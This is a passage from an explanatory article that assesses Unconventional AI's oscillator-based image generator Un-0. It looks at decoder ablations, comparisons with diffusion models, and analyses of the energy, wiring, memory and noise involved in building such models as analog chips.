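A sceptic could suspect that the decoder generates the images mostly on its own. It is an ordinary neural network, and such networks can turn random numbers into pictures without oscillators. If Un-0's decoder were doing this, putting the oscillators on a chip would achieve very little.

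In the model with 4,096 oscillators, the couplings account for 86 per cent of the parameters and the decoder for 12 per cent. This is some evidence that the decoder isn't producing most of the image, but parameter counts don't measure how much each part contributes. Image decoders typically apply the same few parameters at many positions, so a decoder with few parameters can still do a lot of computation.

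An ablation is a better test. Researchers remove or disable part of a model and measure how much worse it gets. Unconventional AI ran ablations of the oscillator dynamics and released the code, so anyone can repeat them. Two comparisons matter most. Training a decoder on random numbers, with no oscillators, shows what the decoder can do alone. Keeping the oscillators but leaving their couplings at random values shows whether the learning matters or whether any complicated motion would do.

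Sun and colleagues made both comparisons on a similar Kuramoto model of their own, also with 4,096 oscillators. The full model averaged an FID of 5.41, compared with 10.02 with random couplings and 10.14 with no oscillators. Oscillators with random couplings barely improved the score, while training the couplings nearly halved it, which is good evidence that learned couplings can improve the images from a model of this kind.

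It also shows how well a decoder can do without oscillators. The decoder in that experiment had 2.33 million parameters, the same number as in the 4,096-oscillator Un-0. Alone, it scored better than the smallest Un-0 and only 1.28 points worse than the 4,096-oscillator version. The two teams trained their models differently, so this gap does not measure how much the oscillators add to Un-0. But it is a good reason to judge future oscillator models by how far they beat their own decoders alone, as well as by their final scores.

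### Comparison with digital image generators

Some press coverage made Un-0 sound like a rival to today's image generators. The Next Web wrote that the company had shown its approach "can replicate conventional AI". Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* compared Un-0 with methods like those used in Stable Diffusion, a well-known model that makes pictures from written descriptions.

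Un-0 is less capable than Stable Diffusion. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, from 2022, produced images of 512 by 512 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's largest images. It also accepted written requests such as "a red bicycle leaning against a yellow wall", while Un-0 accepts only a label from a fixed list. A user can ask Un-0 for a volcano but can't specify the time of day or put a village in front of it. Much of Stable Diffusion's usefulness comes from connecting language to images, a problem Un-0's developers did not have to solve.

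The company itself claims only that Un-0's ImageNet score matches those of leading conventional methods "when they were first published", and it acknowledges that conventional models still do better for their size. The claim about early methods does not extend to CIFAR-10. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, helped make diffusion popular and reported an FID of 3.17 on that dataset. Un-0's 8.86 is well behind, though the 2020 model was nearly twice as large.

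The gap to recent digital models is wider. One-step generators derived from diffusion models have reached FIDs of 1.40 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Un-0's scores are about six times as high, although that does not mean its pictures look six times worse. Digital methods are also still improving. In November, *Decoding Without a Decoder* (Guibas, 2026) lowered the best ImageNet score for one family of digital models from 1.55 to 1.43. FID depends on image size, so that result is only a rough guide to how much Un-0 has to improve.

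The company also described Un-0 as the most capable image generator to use a simulated physical system. On CIFAR-10 that was true for about two months, until Sun and colleagues reported a score of 5.37 for the best run of their Kuramoto model, which has just over half as many parameters. This is encouraging for a research programme because it suggests that Un-0's scores reflect an early design more than a limit on what oscillators can do.

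Un-0 shows that training can find millions of couplings that make a network of idealised oscillators useful for generating images, including recognisable pictures from a thousand classes. This was far from obvious in advance, because the main network follows one fixed equation throughout, without the stacked layers of conventional models, and training has to work through its entire motion. Earlier physics-based generators had mostly been tested on much simpler images, such as handwritten digits.

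Unconventional AI goes further in its post, writing that Un-0 "validates that modern AI workloads can run more efficiently on physical substrates". A simulation can't validate that, because it calculates how ideal oscillators would move, and the only electricity it uses is what powers the digital chip doing the calculation.

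## From simulation to a chip: can it save a thousandfold?

Slides that Krishnamoorthy presented in 2026 give the company's target as "1000x efficiency in 5 years", but don't specify a task or a digital machine for comparison. In October, Reuters described the goal as chips a thousand times more efficient than "current offerings". Live Science made the comparison with image generators based on Stable Diffusion. Unconventional AI's model card for Un-0 gives no figure, only the phrase "dramatically lower energy".

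Whether the company succeeds can depend on the baseline used. The diffusion model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in 2020 ran its network a thousand times to make one image. Some later digital models run a network only once, so they already save roughly a thousandfold over the 2020 model on an ordinary GPU.

GPUs are also improving. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 5.4 over five years. If that continues, a chip that needs a thousandth of the energy of a 2025 GPU will need about 1/190 of the energy of a 2030 one, which would still be a very large saving.

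### Why the remaining digital parts matter

Suppose oscillators take over a fraction f of the original energy use and do that work s times as efficiently. Everything else costs what it did before, so:

total saving = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If the oscillators used no energy, f/s would be zero. Replacing 90 per cent of the original energy use would then give a tenfold saving, and replacing 99 per cent would give a hundredfold saving. A thousandfold saving would still require replacing 99.9 per cent. If the oscillators instead used a thousandth of the energy they replaced, replacing 99.9 per cent would give a saving of only about 500-fold.

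Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for about 5.6. Replacing them with chips that used no electricity would cut the total by a factor of 2.2 if the other processors, network cards and fans stayed the same. Some of that equipment would shrink too, since cooler chips need smaller fans. Still, the power used by the rest of the server is a good reason for Unconventional AI to design whole systems, and it makes the purchase of NeuReality easier to understand.

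### Wang and Achour's estimate

Achour, one of the company's founders, worked with Wang at Stanford on an energy estimate for a chip of this general kind. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) simulates a grid of 56 by 56 oscillators. A quarter of them represent the pixels of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, so the design needs no decoder. The rest are hidden oscillators that influence the visible ones. Each oscillator connects to only 24 others.

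The energy estimate is based on measurements of a real chip built by another team, which has 1,440 oscillators with about eight couplings each. That chip uses about 113 microwatts per oscillator and 23 per coupling. Each oscillator in the new design has 24 couplings and would draw about 721 microwatts, including an extra 10% per coupling for longer wiring. The whole grid of 3,136 oscillators would draw 2.3 watts. An image takes 10 microseconds, so it would use 23 microjoules (millionths of a joule).

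Wang and Achour compare this with 7 to 79 millijoules for digital generators and call the improvement two orders of magnitude, which means about a hundredfold. Their own numbers give a ratio between 300 and 3,400, so the result could fall short of the company's target or pass it, depending on the digital model. Their formula also shows how quickly the saving disappears when the design becomes less frugal:

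| Couplings per oscillator | Precision of each coupling | Energy per image | Saving against 7–79 mJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 bits | 23 µJ | 300 to 3,400 |
| 24 | 8 bits | 0.36 mJ | 19 to 220 |
| 3,135 (all others) | 4 bits | 2.5 mJ | 3 to 32 |

Each extra bit doubles the number of circuit elements in a coupling, which is why going from 4 bits to 8 takes sixteen times as much power. Wang and Achour conclude that efficient chips need sparse connections and low precision. They acknowledge that their estimate leaves out layout effects, such as growing wiring area, that could raise the power.

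The images are much simpler than Un-0's. The model scored an FID of 27.6 on handwritten digits and 80.8 on small pictures of clothing. Unlike Un-0, it also needed four sets of couplings, used one after another while an image formed, and an additional signal to pull each oscillator towards preferred phases. With one fixed set of couplings, the score on digits worsened to 62.7. Without the additional signal, in a plain Kuramoto model like Un-0's, it was 288.8.

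That last result suggests that Unconventional AI can't delete most of Un-0's connections to save energy. It doesn't show that Un-0 would fail on a chip, because Un-0 has a decoder and connects every oscillator to every other. Changing the couplings during generation requires memory and timing circuits beside every coupling, several copies of the chip's core, or pauses to rewrite the values, none of which the energy formula includes.

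### A cheap core and an expensive decoder

Sun and colleagues, at the University of Rochester and Rice University, worked on the harder CIFAR-10 images. They built a model from an Ising machine, in addition to the Kuramoto model that beat Un-0. The Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets, has "spins" that are each +1 or −1. Every pair of spins has a coupling that determines whether agreement or disagreement lowers the system's energy. An Ising machine is hardware that settles towards a low-energy arrangement by itself, and engineers have mostly used them for optimisation problems like planning delivery routes.

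In the Rochester and Rice design, a spin can take any value between −1 and 1, which the hardware stores as the voltage on a capacitor. The energy that the system lowers is:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of spin i, Aᵢⱼ is the coupling between spins i and j, and bᵢ is a bias that pushes spin i in one direction. Two spins with a coupling of 1 and no bias have the same energy, −1, whether both are up or both are down. A bias of 0.5 on one spin lowers the energy of "both up" to −1.5 and raises that of "both down" to −0.5, so "both up" becomes the preferred answer without any change to the coupling.

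The model switches from cats to horses by changing its biases. Each class has its own set, with one bias per spin, and all classes share the couplings. In Un-0, some couplings depend on the class, so a chip would have to rewrite them, and perhaps recalibrate them, whenever a user asked for a different class. The simpler method didn't hurt quality. With 4,096 spins, the Ising version reached an FID of 6.40, which also beat the Un-0 model of that size.

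To estimate energy use, the researchers simulated a 64-spin circuit down to its transistors and layout, then scaled up the result. A 4,096-spin core would draw 1.37 watts for 81 nanoseconds, using 110.6 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per image. That figure assumes each spin keeps a roughly constant number of couplings as the network grows, but the model that scored 6.40 connects every spin to every other. With denser wiring, the projected energy falls to 81 nanojoules because the circuit settles faster, though the power rises to 8 watts. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the large network has 64 times as many spins as the simulated one and about 4,000 times as many possible pairs.

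On a GPU, the decoder would use millijoules per image, thousands of times as much as the core. Sun and colleagues therefore assume it runs on a specialised chip that does the multiplications inside its memory. Even on that chip, the decoder would need up to 5.74 microjoules per image, bringing the total to 5.9. The core accounts for about 2 per cent of that, so making it ten times more efficient would hardly reduce the total. The decoder has only 6 per cent of the model's parameters but uses each of them about 150 times per image.

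The system needs a decoder, but the decoder can be small if the physical part does more of the computation. The Ising model's decoder has a quarter as many parameters as the Kuramoto model's. Alone, with random inputs, it had an average FID of 18.19. Adding spins with random couplings improved this to 13.96, and training the couplings improved it to 6.53. The physical part therefore helps much more than in the Kuramoto version, whose larger decoder did fairly well alone.

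The core itself looks very efficient. On the same in-memory hardware, a single multiplication by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would take about 1.1 microjoules. A digital simulation needs at least one such multiplication at every step, while the circuit would complete its whole evolution using a tenth of the energy of one multiplication. If the projection holds, Rao is right that carrying out this process physically takes far less energy than calculating it.

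The whole system might use about 70 times less energy than a conventional generator on equally efficient hardware, which is well short of a thousandfold saving. Sun and colleagues compare it with conventional generators on a GPU, so some of its advantage comes from giving their decoder better hardware, which a conventional generator could use too. The network in the 2020 diffusion model needs about 6 billion multiplications per run. At the same efficiency, one run would use about 0.4 millijoules, or 70 times as much as the Ising system, and a thousand runs would use 70,000 times as much. The one-run figure is fairer because a modern one-step model of that size would probably also draw better pictures. It is still rough, because nobody has shown that such a model keeps its quality at the low precision of these chips.

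### Wiring

The most common objection to Un-0 is that each coupling would take up space on a chip, and the number of couplings grows with the square of the number of oscillators. Wang and Achour cite two chips that use the same 65-nanometre technology and have the same area, 1.44 square millimetres. The chip that connects each oscillator only to its nearest neighbours holds 560 oscillators, while the one that connects every oscillator to every other holds 30.

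Those 30 oscillators form 435 pairs, so each pair takes about 0.0033 square millimetres. At that density, the 8.4 million pairs in a network of 4,096 oscillators would need about 28,000 square millimetres, or 32 of the largest chips a factory can normally print in one piece. Newer manufacturing would reduce that area a good deal, though analog parts usually shrink less than digital ones. Un-0's biggest version has 16 times as many pairs as the 4,096-oscillator network.

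Sparse wiring is the obvious answer. The Stanford design shows that it can work for digits, but there is no such evidence for colour photographs. The good CIFAR-10 scores come from fully connected networks, and Sun and colleagues list sparser ones as an open question. Someone still has to train a sparse network that generates images as well as a dense one. Conventional neural networks have often worked well with most of their connections removed. Carbin's work on the lottery ticket hypothesis is a well-known example, so the company has relevant expertise.

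### Memory and idle time

A chip also has to store its couplings. At 5 bits each, 8.4 million of them take up 42 million bits. Fetching one bit from the fast memory beside a GPU takes roughly 5 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. Loading the couplings from such memory for each image would use about 210 microjoules, 35 times as much as the rest of the system. To avoid this, the couplings have to stay in place from one image to the next, as they do in the Rochester and Rice design.

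This suits a company that wants to sell answers from its own machines, because it can load one model and use it to serve many customers. A large language model is harder to fit because it may have hundreds of billions of parameters. If every parameter needs its own physical coupling, the model will need many chips, and sending signals between them will use energy too. GPUs partly share this problem, but they can fetch a parameter once and use it for many requests at the same time.

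Analog circuits also tend to draw current while idle. The Ising core finishes in 81 nanoseconds, and the decoder then takes about 57 microseconds, 700 times as long. If the core kept drawing 1.37 watts throughout, it would use 78 microjoules per image, and the total would be 14 times the published estimate. The designer can switch the core off between images or use it to feed several hundred decoders. Both seem feasible, but they add circuits that the estimate doesn't include.

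Converting the results into digital form should take little energy, because the core delivers its 4,096 voltages only once per image. Even at a generous 10 picojoules per conversion, that adds 0.04 microjoules. Conversion would take much more energy in a design that had to convert its signals at every step, as many earlier analog accelerators do between the layers of a neural network.

### Noise and variation

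The simulations suggest that a chip could tolerate some imprecision in its parts. Sun and colleagues rounded their couplings and biases to 4 or 5 bits and added a random error, typically 2 or 5 per cent, to each value. Because they trained the models under these conditions, the FID always rose by less than 0.5. Wang and Achour found that 4-bit couplings worked about as well as 64-bit ones on digits, while 2-bit couplings roughly doubled the FID. A small amount of noise did little harm to their 4-bit model, but four times as much raised its FID from 29.1 to 54.5.

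Real chips vary in less convenient ways. Heat can shift thousands of components in the same direction at once, and a component that is 5 per cent too strong stays that way for every image. Manufacturers may therefore have to measure each chip and adjust its couplings individually, which is slow when there are millions of couplings. Training can also teach a model to tolerate a design's typical faults, provided that engineers know what they are, which they could learn by measuring test chips.

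### Training and language models

Both research teams trained their models on digital computers and plan to use analog hardware only for inference. A successful model is trained once and used billions of times, but developers also train many models that they never release. If training took 20 per cent of a company's AI energy, eliminating the energy used for inference would reduce its total only fivefold. Training an oscillator model may even use more energy than training a conventional one of the same size, since the digital computer has to simulate the physics at every step. Researchers are working on ways to train physical networks directly, which would remove the need for that simulation.

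Text would also be harder to generate than small images. An image model like Un-0 can turn one label into one picture in a single evolution, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, sometimes hundreds of pages. An oscillator system would need a way to keep that text available, which neither Un-0 nor the two academic models has.

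Language models have a similar decoder problem. Their last layer turns the internal state into a score for every possible next token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, this layer does about 7 per cent of the multiplications. If it stayed on a GPU and used the same share of the energy, the saving could not exceed about 14-fold, however efficient the rest became. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the share is about half a per cent and the limit is around 190-fold. To save a thousandfold, Unconventional AI would have to move this layer to more efficient hardware too, or invent a language model that doesn't need it.

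### Chips that exist

Oscillator chips already exist, and some have shown large energy savings in measurements. One called COBI used up to a hundred times less energy than a software solver on optimisation problems, according to the University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests*. Electronics For You's *Silicon Oscillators Reinvent AI Computing* reported in 2026 that a team at KAIST in South Korea had built another from standard transistors, so ordinary chip factories could make it. But optimisation is the natural task for this hardware, and it doesn't require a decoder or millions of learned couplings.

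Other startups want to use physics differently, by computing with randomness. Normal Computing has built a thermodynamic prototype, in which random electrical fluctuations do part of the computation. The company used the prototype, which has eight coupled circuits on a printed circuit board, to draw random samples and invert small matrices. It finished designing a silicon chip, CN101, in 2025. Extropic has projected a saving of about 10,000 times over GPUs on a simple image benchmark. When Wang and Achour ran Extropic's published method on digits, it scored an FID of 107.8, much worse than the 27.6 their own method scored. Very large savings are easier to project when the images are simple and the quality is low.

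Startups building digital chips promise smaller savings but can deliver them sooner. Positron has advertised inference with up to 66 per cent less power than Nvidia's H100, about a threefold saving, on systems already on sale. Taalas builds a model's parameters permanently into a chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from separate memory. It says this cut power about tenfold for a small version of Llama. These machines run existing language models, and Unconventional AI will have to compete with their successors.

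Little is known about the company's own hardware. In June 2026 the company planned to release schematics for a physical chip soon, according to The Next Web, but they do not seem to have appeared. Rao told Reuters in October that "things have gone a lot faster than anticipated", and a first test chip in under a year is fast for a new analog design. The published interview doesn't include the number of oscillators on that chip or its nearly finished successor, how they are connected, or how much energy they use.
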